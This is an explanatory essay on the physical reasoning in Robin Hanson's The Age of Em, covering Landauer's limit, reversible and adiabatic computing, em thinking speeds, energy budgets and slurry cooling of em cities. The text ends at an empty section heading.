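# Robin Hanson's physical analysis of brain emulations in The Age of Em

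## What does Hanson assume, and which physics does the analysis use?

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016, revised 2018) forecasts a world in which computer models of human brains do most of the work. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, calls such a model an "em", short for emulation. Much of the book concerns wages, firms and social life among ems, but in an early part Hanson uses ordinary physics to work out how fast they could think, how much energy they would use and how their cities would stay cool. He has a master's degree in physics from the University of Chicago, spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, and published a paper in 1992 on reversible computing, the technique behind the book's energy estimates.

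### From a brain to an em

An em is made from one particular person's brain. Hanson (2012), in his Singularity Summit talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, listed the technologies needed to make one: fast and highly parallel computers, a way to scan a brain at fine spatial and chemical resolution, and a good enough model of every type of brain cell. A cell model describes how that type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones and into changes of its own internal state. Engineers would fit the scan to the cell models, connect the models in the pattern of the original brain, and run the result. If the models are good enough, the em behaves as the original person would, so people can talk to it and offer it a job. Nobody needs to know how a brain produces thought to make an em.

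Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, dates the arrival of all three technologies to later this century. On the book's website, Hanson gives a slightly looser estimate, "within perhaps a century", and leaves open which of the three will be ready last. If the computers are last, people can see the change coming and many can take part, but if the cell models are last, the change is sudden and only a few can take part early.

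### The method, and the assumption that matters most

Hanson spends little effort on proving that ems will exist. He assumes that they are cheap to make, then applies consensus science to one topic after another and combines the results into a self-consistent scenario. Where he does not know a value, he picks either the most likely one or, according to his chapter summaries, one simple enough to support further analysis. Some numbers in the scenario may therefore have been chosen for simplicity rather than likelihood, so it is worth checking the reason for each.

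He also assumes competitive markets with little regulation. In the 2012 talk he defended this as the case economists predict best, and as a reference point for judging any regulation one might want. The physical chapters also depend heavily on this assumption. If firms that run their hardware at wasteful speeds lose business to firms that don't, the cheapest arrangement physics allows is a reasonable forecast of what people will build.

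Hanson's most consequential assumption is that people can copy an em and run it at different speeds, but cannot redesign it. A kilo-em thinks 1,000 times as fast as a human and a milli-em at a thousandth of human speed, and Hanson takes the cost to be roughly proportional to speed over a wide range. In the talk he described an em as an opaque black box: nobody can combine parts of two ems, merge two copies that have had different experiences, or take out just the part that is good at music. The book is slightly less strict and allows "a limited set of tweaks". Better hardware therefore yields more human minds, or faster ones, but not minds of a new design. Hanson assumes ems will be hard to redesign because brains are complex and he expects researchers to still understand them poorly when the first ems arrive, which he thinks will happen before other kinds of AI are halfway to human ability.

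Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2016), a blog post, includes among the book's most uncertain claims the idea that human-level intelligence is too complex to understand soon. Hanson limits his scenario to an early era and does not deny that redesign comes later. But he has no measurement of how long that era lasts, and an em that runs a thousand times faster than a neuroscientist could presumably study brains a thousand times faster.

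### The baseline scenario

In Hanson's baseline, many billions of ems, perhaps trillions, live in a few dense, hot cities on Earth. Because an em is a computer file, the supply of workers grows as fast as factories can make computers, and competition pushes wages down to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and its utilities. Hanson explains in his essay *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015) that industrial economies can build machines quickly but cannot produce skilled workers quickly, so each further machine adds less. Once factories can produce both, this limit disappears, and an economy that now doubles about every fifteen years might double in a month, a week or even less. The chapter summaries give a doubling time of a few weeks, which Hanson estimates from the time factories need to duplicate their own mass and from the historical trend in growth rates. The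 whole era lasts a year or two of calendar time. Twelve monthly doublings would multiply the economy by about 4,000, and a kilo-em would live through a thousand subjective years during that year.

The cities are hot because computing gives off heat, but thermodynamics requires less of that heat than one might expect.

### Why erasing a bit makes heat

The known laws of physics are, to a good approximation, one-to-one, meaning that the exact state of a closed system at one moment fixes its state at every earlier and later moment. Hanson (1992) explains this in *Reversible Agents* by counting states. If a system is in one of ten possible states now, it will be in one of ten at any later time. The number cannot shrink to five, because then two different pasts would have led to the same present.

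Now take a memory cell that may hold a 0 or a 1, and force it to 0. Two possible states of the cell have become one. The laws of physics do not let the two histories merge, so the difference between them has to survive somewhere else, in practice in the jostling of atoms around the cell. The surroundings now have twice as many possible states as before. Entropy is Boltzmann's constant k times the natural logarithm of the number of equally likely states, so the entropy of the surroundings has risen by k ln 2, and at temperature T that means at least kT ln 2 of heat. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, published this result in 1961, and the quantity now carries the name Landauer limit. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, it comes to:

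- kT = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin × 300 kelvin = 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ joules
- kT ln 2 = 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ × 0.693 = 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules

Published values of 2.8, 2.9 and 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased differ only in rounding and in the room temperature assumed. At these values, one joule, about the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre, is enough to erase some 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

Computers erase bits all the time, mostly without any instruction to do so. An AND gate, one of the basic parts of a processor, has two inputs and one output. The output is 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 for the other three combinations. From an output of 0 one cannot work back to the inputs. As Hanson counts it, two bits went in and one came out, so the gate lost one bit. (If all four input combinations are equally likely, the average loss is slightly larger, 1.19 bits, because three of the four end in the same output.)

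Physicists have measured the Landauer limit directly. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, trapped a microscopic particle in a potential with two wells, so that its position stored one bit. They erased the bit by driving the particle into a chosen well. Slower erasures produced less heat, and the average levelled off at the limit. Hong (2014), in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits*, found agreement with the limit to within two standard deviations for tiny magnets, which are closer to real memory hardware.

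Some philosophers of physics have argued that a machine could return its memory to a standard state without releasing the heat that Landauer's principle requires, by running one routine if the memory holds a 0 and another if it holds a 1. Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, replies that the two routines must end at the same next instruction, and that merging two paths of a program loses information just as erasure does. He is more sympathetic to the objection that the principle is not independent of the second law of thermodynamics. This hardly matters for an estimate like Hanson's, because a limit that follows from the second law is about as secure as any in physics.

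### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit sets a minimum energy for erasing information, but a computer can work without erasing any. Engineers can replace the AND gate with a gate that has three input wires and three output wires. It passes the first two values through unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. Each of the eight possible inputs gives a different output, so no information is lost. If the third wire starts at 0, it ends up carrying the AND of the other two.

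A machine built this way keeps a record of everything it has done, and the record eventually fills the memory. Erasing it then uses the energy the machine had saved, so the design only postpones the energy use. Landauer concluded that the idea was a dead end, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025).

His IBM colleague Charles Bennett showed how to compute without erasing anything in *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (1973). The machine first computes forwards and saves every intermediate result. It then copies the answer into blank memory, which loses no information because subtracting the original from the copy would restore the blank. Finally, it runs the computation backwards, and each step removes the record left by the matching forward step. The memory then holds the input and the answer, and everything else is blank again.

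Running a program reversibly in this way takes more time and memory. The job takes about twice as many steps, and a job of n steps needs room for about n temporary records. Bennett showed how to reduce the memory needed by cutting the job into segments and cleaning up after each one. If the original program used s units of memory, the temporary storage then falls to about 2√(ns). For a million steps and 100 units of memory, that is 20,000 units instead of a million, although the machine must now go through every original step twice forwards and twice backwards. The size of such overheads for useful programs is not well known. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), Frank, a specialist in reversible computing then at Sandia National Laboratories, said that simulating a reversible physical system adds no substantial overhead, but that other tasks do. Simulating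 a brain probably adds overhead too, since Frank also described most biological signalling as highly dissipative.

Bennett's machine also stops when it has its answer, whereas an em keeps running and taking in information about a changing world. Hanson considered such a mind in 1992 and concluded that it must still erase some bits.

### Why slow switching loses less

Avoiding erasure removes the lower bound on heat, but a circuit can still produce heat. In an ordinary chip, a gate switches when a supply at fixed voltage V suddenly connects to a wire that stores charge, with capacitance C. The supply delivers energy CV². Half of it is stored on the wire, and the other half, ½CV², turns to heat in the circuit's resistance. Lowering the resistance does not reduce this heat, because it also increases the current.

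Raising the supply voltage gradually, over a time T, does reduce the heat, because the supply voltage is then never far above the voltage on the wire. The current is a steady CV/T. The heat is the current squared times the resistance R times T, which gives (RC/T) × CV², as long as T is much longer than RC, the circuit's natural charging time. Doubling T therefore halves the heat, and when T is 20 times RC, the loss is a tenth of that in the ordinary gate. Engineers call this adiabatic operation, and they usually recover the stored charge as well, by lowering the supply voltage just as gradually.

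The energy a gate uses per operation is proportional to its speed, as Hanson (2013) noted in the blog post *A Future Of Pipes*. A gate at half speed uses half the energy per operation and performs half as many operations per second, so it draws a quarter of the power. Two gates at half speed therefore do the same work as one at full speed for half the energy. This suits any computation that splits into many parallel parts, and a brain's is an extreme example.

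Real transistors follow the rule only up to a point. *RENESIS* (2026), a paper on designing adiabatic circuits, adds two terms to the energy loss. One is a fixed amount that slowing down does not reduce, and the other is leakage that grows with the time each operation takes. Below some speed, slowing down further therefore increases the loss. Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial (2026), in *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock*, simulated adiabatic gates in a modern chip process. They traced part of the fixed loss to charge that cannot return to the supply once the voltage drops below the level at which the transistor conducts. Their gates used up to about five times less energy than conventional ones. Their figures for the simplest gate, running at nearly 8 gigahertz, imply between 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ and 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per clock cycle, depending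 on how one counts the delay. That is at least 30,000 times the Landauer limit. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) gives a figure of about a billion times the limit for modern computers, which must include much more than the switching of a single gate.

Hanson's calculations therefore depend on hardware with little residue or leakage, which nobody has built. Frank told Open Philanthropy that he knew of no fundamental limit on how far engineers could improve the tradeoff between speed and loss, but that there might be one. In 1992 Hanson expected the loss per logic operation to fall below one bit by 2015, but in 2013 he moved that date to around 2035.

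## How fast could an em think, and what would speed cost?

Because an em's computation can run in parallel, engineers can save energy by using many slow gates or make the em think faster by adding hardware. Hanson's "top cheap" speed is the highest speed at which cost is still nearly proportional to speed. In the book's chapter *Scales*, he estimates it from the time signals take to travel between neurons and the time a computer needs to work out when a neuron fires.

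### Two estimates of the top cheap speed

Human nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second. On an electronic circuit board, signals travel at about half the speed of light, or 150 million metres per second. The ratio depends on the fibre:

- fastest fibres: 150,000,000 ÷ 120 = 1.25 million
- slowest fibres: 150,000,000 ÷ 0.5 = 300 million

Hanson gives the range of possible speedups as one million to 300 million. The lower figure matters more for a whole brain. An em behaves like the original person only if its signals keep their relative timing, so they must all speed up by the same factor. The fastest nerve fibres limit that factor, because circuits have the smallest speed advantage over them.

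These ratios hold for hardware the size of a brain. Hanson points out that smaller hardware has shorter delays and so allows proportionally higher speeds. Larger hardware allows only lower speeds. If an em is spread across a hall 100 metres wide, about 700 times the width of a brain, the limit falls from 1.25 million to less than 2,000. A mega-em, which thinks a million times as fast as a human, needs about a million times as much hardware as a human-speed em. If all of that has to fit in the volume of a brain, about 1.3 litres, the hardware for one human-speed em can take up little more than a cubic millimetre.

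The other estimate starts from the neuron itself, which usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react. The fastest electronic circuits switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second, about 10 billion times faster. A program that imitates a neuron needs many such cycles, and Hanson tries 10,000:

- 10,000 × 1.5 trillionths of a second = 15 billionths of a second
- 20 thousandths of a second ÷ 15 billionths of a second = 1.3 million

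Hanson uses 10,000 cycles as an illustration. He reasons that quite complex parallel programs can run in that many cycles, so a neuron program probably could too.

The hardware assumption is optimistic, because signals in an ordinary processor have to pass through a chain of gates in each clock cycle. At 5 gigahertz, near the top of what chips on sale reach, a cycle lasts 200 trillionths of a second, and the same program would run only 10,000 times as fast as a neuron. The 20-millisecond assumption is also optimistic. Neuron simulations commonly advance in steps of about 0.1 milliseconds, so the program would have to compute 200 steps in 10,000 cycles, which leaves only 50 cycles per step. However, a circuit built only to imitate one neuron might need far fewer cycles than a general program.

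Hanson himself says that speeds of a million times human speed are feasible if energy and cooling are cheap enough for people to use the fastest circuits at a profit. Otherwise, the top cheap speed is lower. This condition is serious because a gate uses more energy per operation the faster it runs. His figure was also higher in his 2012 talk, where he assumed that cost stays roughly proportional to speed up to ten million times human speed. The millionfold figure, which also appears in arguments that one AI system could outgrow the rest of the world, is therefore a rough estimate for hardware that nobody has built.

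### Why twice the speed costs about twice as much

Suppose one processor simulates a thousand neurons at human speed by updating them in turn. If a second processor takes over 500 of them, each processor finishes its round in half the time. The em now thinks twice as fast, and its owner rents twice as much hardware. An hour of the em's subjective time costs the same as before, because it uses double the hardware for half as long. Hanson explains em speeds in these terms in an interview on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show.

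This works until every neuron has its own processor. After that, more processors don't help much, and engineers have to use faster components, shorter wires and stronger cooling. Each further one percent of speed then raises the cost by more than one percent.

The rule also fails at very low speeds. Grace (2015) explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* that an em at half speed needs half the computing but just as much memory, since its mind has the same contents. Slowing down stops being worthwhile once memory is the main cost. Hanson estimated the slowest worthwhile speed from the brain's estimated memory and computing needs and the current prices of each. His estimate ranges from a hundred-trillionth to a millionth of human speed, a factor of 100 million. Even the upper end of that range supports the statement in the book's *Introduction* that cost is proportional to speed from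 a million times slower than humans to a million times faster.

Hanson's ems gain speed by using more processors, each at the same clock rate as before. This avoids the loss of efficiency from speeding up a single processor, which usually needs a higher voltage and draws disproportionately more power at a higher clock rate. If ems relied on faster clocks instead, a thousandfold speedup should cost far more than a thousand times as much.

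The overheads of parallel work are harder to dismiss. By Amdahl's law, if 0.1 percent of a job has to run in sequence, adding processors can never make the job run more than 1,000 times faster. A brain seems to have no central step that everything else must wait for, so the sequential part of an emulation may be tiny, but the processors still have to exchange signals.

We can roughly estimate the size of this problem by dividing the simulated brain into cubes, one per processor. Nerve signals travel slowly and have to pass through neighbouring cubes, so each cube needs fresh information only from its immediate neighbours. With 1,000 times as many processors, each cube is a tenth as wide and has a hundredth of the surface. It also runs 1,000 times as fast, so each processor has to exchange ten times as much data per second. At a million times human speed, each processor has to exchange 100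 times as much.

Whether this matters depends on communication's share of the cost at human speed. If that share is 1 percent, a subjective hour costs about 9 percent more at 1,000 times human speed and about twice as much at a million times, so Hanson's rule is good enough. If the share is half, a subjective hour at 1,000 times human speed costs five or six times as much, and fast ems would be much rarer than he expects.

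### What present machines and prices suggest

Current brain simulations show how fast artificial neurons can run and how much hardware a whole brain would need. Heidelberg University's BrainScaleS-2 chip imitates neurons with small analogue circuits and runs about 1,000 times as fast as biology, but it has only 512 neurons. In 2025, researchers at the Allen Institute in Seattle and the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse cortex with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion connections. The simulation took 32 seconds to cover one second of brain time.

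A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 9,500 times as many as the mouse model. If the computation required grows in proportion to the number of neurons, simulating a human brain in the same detail would take about 300,000 times Fugaku's computing power at human speed, and 300 million times at the speed of a kilo-em. An adequate em might need more or less detail than the mouse model. Either way, artificial neurons already run at the speed Hanson expects of a typical em, and the difficulty is building and connecting enough of them.

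The AI company Anthropic sells output from the same language model at two speeds, which gives a market price for faster thinking, though not by ems. A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) after another, but many chips can share the arithmetic for each token. Similarly, an em's moments follow one another, but its neurons work side by side within each moment. If the cost per second of running the model were strictly proportional to its speed, a token would cost the same at either speed, because the extra hardware would finish sooner.

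In practice, faster tokens cost more. When Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, customers paid up to six times the standard rate per token for 2.5 times the speed, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. The premium has since fallen. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists output from that newer model at $40 per million tokens, or $80 in a fast mode with up to 2.5 times the speed. If the hourly price rose only in proportion to speed, an hour of continuous fast output would cost 2.5 times as much as an hour of standard output. It cost up to 15 times as much in February and costs up to five times as much now.

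These are prices, however, and a seller can charge impatient customers more than the extra hardware costs. Willison (2026) notes in *Claude*, a blog entry on the February launch, that Anthropic halved the price of the fast mode until 16 February, so the premium rose from a factor of three to a factor of six within days with no change in the technology. Customers can also get more speed for less money when the technology improves. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that the new models produce tokens up to 30 percent faster than the previous ones, at a price 20 percent lower. A factor of 2.5 is also a narrow range from which to judge a factor of 1,000, so the prices are only weak evidence against Hanson's rule.

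### How far apart can fast ems meet, and why would their bodies be small?

Most ems work in virtual reality, where two of them can share a room while their hardware is in different places. The room feels natural as long as neither notices the delay. In his talk, Hanson took the fastest human reaction time, about a tenth of a second, as the threshold. A kilo-em reacts in a thousandth of that, 0.1 milliseconds. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, so the other em can be at most 15 kilometres away if a signal and its reply are both to arrive within it.

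The same reasoning gives the distances below. The heights are for ems with robotic bodies, and each is a person's height of 1.7 metres divided by the em's speed.

| Speed relative to a human | Reaction time | Greatest meeting distance | Height of a matching body | Calendar time for a 100-year career |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 seconds | 15,000 km | 1.7 m | 100 years |
| 16 | 6 milliseconds | 940 km | 11 cm | 6 years |
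| 256 | 0.4 milliseconds | 59 km | 7 mm | 143 days |
| 1,000 | 0.1 milliseconds | 15 km | 1.7 mm | 37 days |
| 4,100 | 0.02 milliseconds | 3.7 km | 0.4 mm | 9 days |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 microseconds | 15 m | 0.002 mm | 53 minutes |

In the talk, Hanson rounded these distances to 1,000 kilometres at 16 times human speed and 60 kilometres at 256 times. He said that at 16 million times, ems could interact immediately only within about a metre, "a very small distance to cram hardware into".

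The distances are based on signals travelling at the full speed of light. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of that speed, which cuts the kilo-em's 15 kilometres to 10, and switching equipment adds further delay. But Hanson's threshold is strict. Telephone engineers accept a one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds in ordinary conversation, three times what he allows. With that tolerance, kilo-ems could talk over 30 kilometres of fibre, though they might notice the lag in fast activities such as table tennis.

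The body size that suits an em depends on its speed, because small things vibrate and swing faster than large ones. A tuning fork a tenth the size rings at ten times the pitch. Hanson observed that human limbs can't go back and forth much more than ten times a second, which matches a reaction time of a tenth of a second. A much faster mind in a human-sized body would spend most of its time waiting for its limbs to move, and a slower one would be clumsy. An em at 16 times human speed would therefore feel comfortable in a body a sixteenth as tall. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) had already applied this rule to a body 7 millimetres tall at about 260 times human speed. Its brain would use about 16 watts and would fit inside its head if engineers could build computers from moving parts of molecular size. Such a body would glow in air, so the em might prefer to live under water.

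A kilo-em this small would take about 19 milliseconds to fall from its own height, which it would experience as 19 seconds. Wind would push it around far more than it would a human-sized body, because a small body has more surface area for its weight.

Few ems would need such bodies. Hanson guessed that about 20 percent of work is physical, and that bodies would suit the task, from a tiny one for a miniature factory to a huge one for a supertanker. In a virtual meeting, a fast em can look as tall as everyone else. An em's brain can also be outside its body if the two are close enough for the body to react in time.

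### Why about 1,000 times human speed?

If a subjective hour costs about the same at every speed up to the top cheap speed, hardware prices don't determine how fast ems run. Memory costs even favour faster ems, since one fast em can do the work of many slow copies with a single set of memories. But Hanson expects most ems to run far below the top cheap speed. In *Variations*, a later chapter, he puts the typical speed within a factor of four of 1,000 times human speed, or about 250 to 4,000 times.

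He gets the figure by comparing careers with economic growth. An em can work for about a subjective century before its mind becomes too inflexible to compete with younger ones. At 1,000 times human speed, that century takes 37 days, close to the month in which he expects the em economy to double. In the blog post *Researcher Returns Diminish*, Hanson explains that an em whose career fits into one doubling time can keep using its early training until it retires. If the economy doubles every 30 days, it grows about 2.3-fold during that career. At 250 times human speed, the same career takes 146 days and the economy grows almost thirtyfold, so the em's job would change several times before it retired.

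Hanson asks for more stability here than people have now. In an economy that doubles every fifteen years, output grows more than sixfold over a 40-year career, and people cope by retraining. An em with a century-long career would face the same sixfold growth at about 450 times human speed. Hanson also expects em growth to come more from additional ems than from innovation. If so, jobs should change less with each doubling than they do today, and a slower em could keep up. Both considerations favor speeds in the lower half of his range. A shorter doubling time would favor higher speeds. If the economy doubled every week, an em would have to run at about 5,200 times human speed to fit a century into one doubling.

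The need for meetings limits how fast an em can usefully think. A kilo-em can meet anyone within 15 kilometres without a noticeable delay, which is enough for a large city. At 4,100 times human speed, the distance is under 4 kilometres, and many colleagues and customers would be out of reach. Fast ems could pay for hardware near the city centre, where more ems are close by, but land there is expensive. They could also think fast when alone and move to slower hardware for distant meetings, as Hanson allows ems to do. The limit therefore depends on how much of an em's work requires talking to particular people in other parts of the city. A manager may spend most of their working time this way, while a programmer who works alone could run much faster.

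Ems who work together would want to run at the same speed, so Hanson expects speeds to fall into a few classes. Each class was 16 times as fast as the one below in the talk, and is about eight times as fast in the chapter summaries. Managers would often run faster than their workers. Hanson described a firm of 341 people in which one boss running at 21 times the usual speed replaces the top 21 managers, which removes the need for meetings among them. Retired ems could slow to a thousandth of their working speed, at about a thousandth of the cost, and the world would seem to them to speed up.

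According to *Variations*, typical speeds may also fall during the em era, because cities will widen as the economy grows and signals will take longer to cross them. Hanson expects a slow decline, but that requires hardware to shrink quickly. If a city's volume grew 4,000-fold along with the economy over a year, and its shape stayed the same, it would become 16 times as wide. To keep meeting people on the far side, an em would have to slow from 1,000 times human speed to about 60 times.

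## How much energy would ems use, and how would their cities be cooled?

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If an em used the same energy per subjective hour, a kilo-em would draw 20 kilowatts and a billion kilo-ems would draw 20 terawatts, about as much as humanity uses now. Hanson expects many more ems than that, so they would have to be more efficient than brains.

Present hardware is far less efficient than a brain. Fugaku, the supercomputer that simulated a mouse cortex, draws about 30 megawatts, so the 300,000 Fugakus needed to run one human-speed em in the same detail would draw 9 terawatts. Simpler cell models might need far less power. Hanson expects ems to use "much less energy" than brains running at the same speed, assuming reversible hardware with slow, adiabatic gates.

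### Why half the budget goes on energy and cooling

Slow gates save energy, but their owner needs more of them to do the same work. Hanson finds the best compromise in a few lines at the end of *A Future Of Pipes*. Suppose a firm rents N processors and runs each at speed s. Let p be the rent for one processor and its space, and q the price of energy and cooling for one processor at speed 1. An adiabatic processor's energy use per operation is proportional to its speed, so its power use grows with the square of its speed. This gives:

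- output = Ns
- cost = pN + qNs²
- cost per operation = p/s + qs

The two terms in the last line, p/s and qs, multiply to pq at any speed. Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, so the cost is lowest when p/s = qs, or s = √(p/q). At that speed the firm spends as much on processors as on energy and cooling, and each operation costs 2√(pq).

If hardware becomes four times cheaper, the best speed halves. The hardware half of the budget then buys four times as many processors, each drawing a quarter of the power, so the energy bill stays the same. Four times as many processors running at half the speed do twice the work. If energy becomes four times cheaper instead, output also doubles, because the same number of processors run twice as fast.

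Progress in hardware therefore raises output per dollar more slowly than it does today. If hardware prices halved every two years, output per dollar would double only every four years. Frank likewise reported in *Introduction to Reversible Computing*, a paper from about 2005, that the advantages of reversible machines grow only as square roots or cube roots of improvements in the technology.

The rule also implies that computing firms would spend a much larger share of their money on energy and cooling. At a fixed voltage, an ordinary chip uses about the same energy per operation at any clock speed, so its owner has little reason to slow it down. An AI chip that costs $30,000 and draws 1 kilowatt uses about $2,800 of electricity in four years at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, less than a tenth of its purchase price. Hanson expects energy and cooling to reach half of the total cost, and his chapter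 summaries apply the same split to factories that use adiabatic reversible manufacturing.

The share of spending that goes to energy and cooling could differ from the half that the algebra gives. Running processors at twice the lowest-cost speed, or at half of it, raises the cost per operation by only 25 percent but moves that share to 80 or 20 percent, respectively. Firms would settle near an even split only if competition were strong enough to make that 25 percent matter, as Hanson assumes it would be. Real gates also have a fixed energy loss per operation and some leakage, and both push energy's share above half.

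### Fast minds on slow gates

An em can run fast on slow gates if it has enough of them. The prices of hardware and energy set the best gate speed, and the owner then picks the number of gates needed to run the em at the speed the job requires. A kilo-em and a human-speed em can therefore use the same energy per subjective hour. Near the top cheap speed, adding gates no longer helps, so each gate has to switch faster and uses more energy per operation.

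An em can also change speed temporarily on the same hardware. By the same arithmetic as before, a subjective hour costs 25 percent more when the em doubles the speed of its gates, and a little more than twice as much when it quadruples their speed. Short sprints before a deadline would be affordable, provided the cooling system can handle four times the normal heat at double speed, or sixteen times at quadruple speed.

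### What a reversible mind still has to erase

An em never reaches a final answer, so it has to work in rounds. In each round it undoes its intermediate steps, then erases what is left. The length of a round is called the reversing period. A longer period means fewer erasures but requires more memory to store records of the steps not yet undone.

Hanson's 1992 paper sketched a design that keeps such a mind running at a steady speed. The design nests short rounds inside longer ones, and one set of computing units runs forwards while a second set undoes earlier work. With three levels of nesting and ten steps at each level, the mind erases one memory register every 1,000 cycles. It needs six computing units and about 60 registers, while recording every cycle would take 1,000 registers. But the six units only do the work of one ordinary unit, so the price p in the cost rule must include that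 overhead.

Slides for one of Hanson's talks give a formula for the reversing period, R = ln 2 · √(q/4ap), but do not define the symbols. In one reading that fits the cost rule, p is the price of hardware, q is the price of energy in units of kT, and a is the energy a gate loses per operation at speed 1, in the same units. The cheapest operation then costs 2√(apq) in hardware and energy combined, and erasing one bit costs at least q ln 2. Dividing this minimum erasure cost by the operation cost gives the formula on the slides, so R would be the number of operations that cost as much as erasing one bit. On this reading, the period gets longer if hardware is cheaper and shorter if gates lose more energy.

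The 1992 paper also examines which erasures a thinking agent cannot avoid, using the example of a robot that looks for food in a maze. The robot can record every wall it senses, find and eat the food, then retrace its path and undo each record. It then has nothing to erase, but it doesn't remember where the food was. Remembering the place would use up blank memory. If the walls move during the search, the robot can no longer undo its old measurements by repeating them, so it has to erase them.

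Hanson concluded that observing a changing world is probably the largest of these unavoidable uses of energy. An agent can reduce it by summarising its observations quickly. For example, the robot can replace its detailed record of a blind alley with a single "dead end" tag and undo the details before the walls move. Communication takes less energy, at least over short distances. Two agents who start their rounds together can send each other messages and later "unsend" them, so that neither has to erase anything. If a message takes longer to arrive than a round lasts, one of them has to use energy to erase information.

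Erasing this information would take very little energy. The human eye sends the brain roughly 10 million bits per second. Erasing all of them at the Landauer limit would take 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ watts at human speed, or about 30 watts for a trillion kilo-ems together. An em would have to erase more than raw visual input, but for any hardware now in prospect, energy losses in the gates matter far more than erasure.

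### How close are real chips?

Hanson first forecast that the loss per logic operation would fall below one bit by 2015, because it had been falling tenfold every five years for decades. That date and his later one, 2035, were both a little over twenty years away when he gave them. Frank made a similar mistake, predicting that ordinary chips would stop improving by about 2015.

Frank's reasoning nevertheless reveals a problem with Hanson's forecast. A logic signal needs about 100 kT of energy to stand out reliably from thermal noise, and an ordinary gate throws that energy away when it switches. This is about 140 times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit, so an ordinary reliable gate can never get down to that limit. Sandia National Laboratories (2022) put the practical limit for fast ordinary logic much higher, at about 500 electronvolts, or 28,000 times the Landauer limit. Sandia also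 estimates, on an undated page, that thermal noise leaves room for at most a 50-fold reduction from current energy levels. Engineers who want larger reductions will have to recycle signal energy long before ordinary gates come near the Landauer limit.

*Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory* (2026) attributes the excess largely to the heat released when the capacitors that store each bit discharge. In the paper's model, DRAM-type memory cells lose the least energy when they operate very slowly, unlike ordinary logic circuits, which keep dissipating power while they wait.

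The London company Vaire Computing has built the most advanced reversible chip on silicon. In August 2025, its test chip, Ice River, used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. The chip combines reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that gradually raises and lowers the voltage. In eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy*, Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley said the first chip held only simple logic (unoptimised adders and shift registers) because the engineers had concentrated on the resonator that recycles the energy.

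von Hippel (2025), in *Vaire Computing aims to tame the AI energy crisis*, reports that the company plans a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028, and that theory allows gains of up to 4,000 times. Fanatical Futurist's *Reversible computing breakthroughs could reduce AI energy consumption x4000 fold* (2025) puts the full gain "10 or 15 years out", which would be between 2035 and 2040. That agrees with Hanson's later date, but going from a 30 percent saving to a 4,000-fold gain is a very large step.

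The hardware half of Hanson's cost rule may be just as difficult. *ZettaLith* (2025), a design study for AI chips, rejects Vaire's approach because one resonator can be 34 micrometres across. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a circle that wide could hold about 90,000 transistors. Many gates can share a resonator, but if reversible hardware still cost four times as much per gate, each operation would cost twice as much, even at the speed that minimises cost.

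Superconducting circuits lose much less energy. Researchers at Yokohama National University have made working reversible superconducting chips, and Sandia reports simulations in which their losses fall below the Landauer limit even at 4 kelvin. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, describes a superconducting memory bit that uses an estimated five times the minimum energy at −269°C. Refrigeration offsets much of this saving. Even an ideal refrigerator needs about 70 joules of work to move one joule of heat from that temperature to a warm room, and real ones need several times more. For ordinary erasure, this cancels the benefit of a lower Landauer limit in the cold. Reversible circuits can still save energy overall if their losses are small enough to make up for the energy used in refrigeration.

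### Ice in, hot water out

However efficient the gates, a dense city full of them needs cooling. In Hanson's chapter summaries, pipes may push in a slurry of ice and water and carry out water near boiling, so the hardware has to work at that temperature too. A cubic metre of slurry that is a quarter ice by weight has a mass of about 980 kilograms. If it leaves at 95°C, it absorbs:

- melting the ice: 245 kg × 334 kilojoules per kg = 82 megajoules
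- warming the water from 0 to 95°C: 980 kg × 4.19 kilojoules per kg per degree × 95 degrees = 390 megajoules

One cubic metre of slurry per second therefore carries away about 0.47 gigawatts of heat. Most of this comes from the wide temperature range, and the ice adds about a fifth. At the brain's 20 watts, a billion kilo-ems would need about 42,000 cubic metres of slurry per second, more than twice the flow of the Mississippi. If reversible hardware cut their energy use a hundredfold, they would need about 420 cubic metres per second, the flow of a modest river.

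Today's AI data centres use much less of the available temperature range. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has a planned capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts. Racks of the kind installed there typically take in water at 25 to 45°C and warm it by about 10 degrees, so removing 1.2 gigawatts takes about 29 cubic metres of water per second. With Hanson's slurry, 2.5 cubic metres per second would be enough. Operators in Texas have plenty of room for pipes, and using warm water saves them the cost of refrigeration. In a crowded em city, where space is expensive, making ice could be worthwhile because it allows narrower pipes.

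### Why pipes would not limit the size of a city

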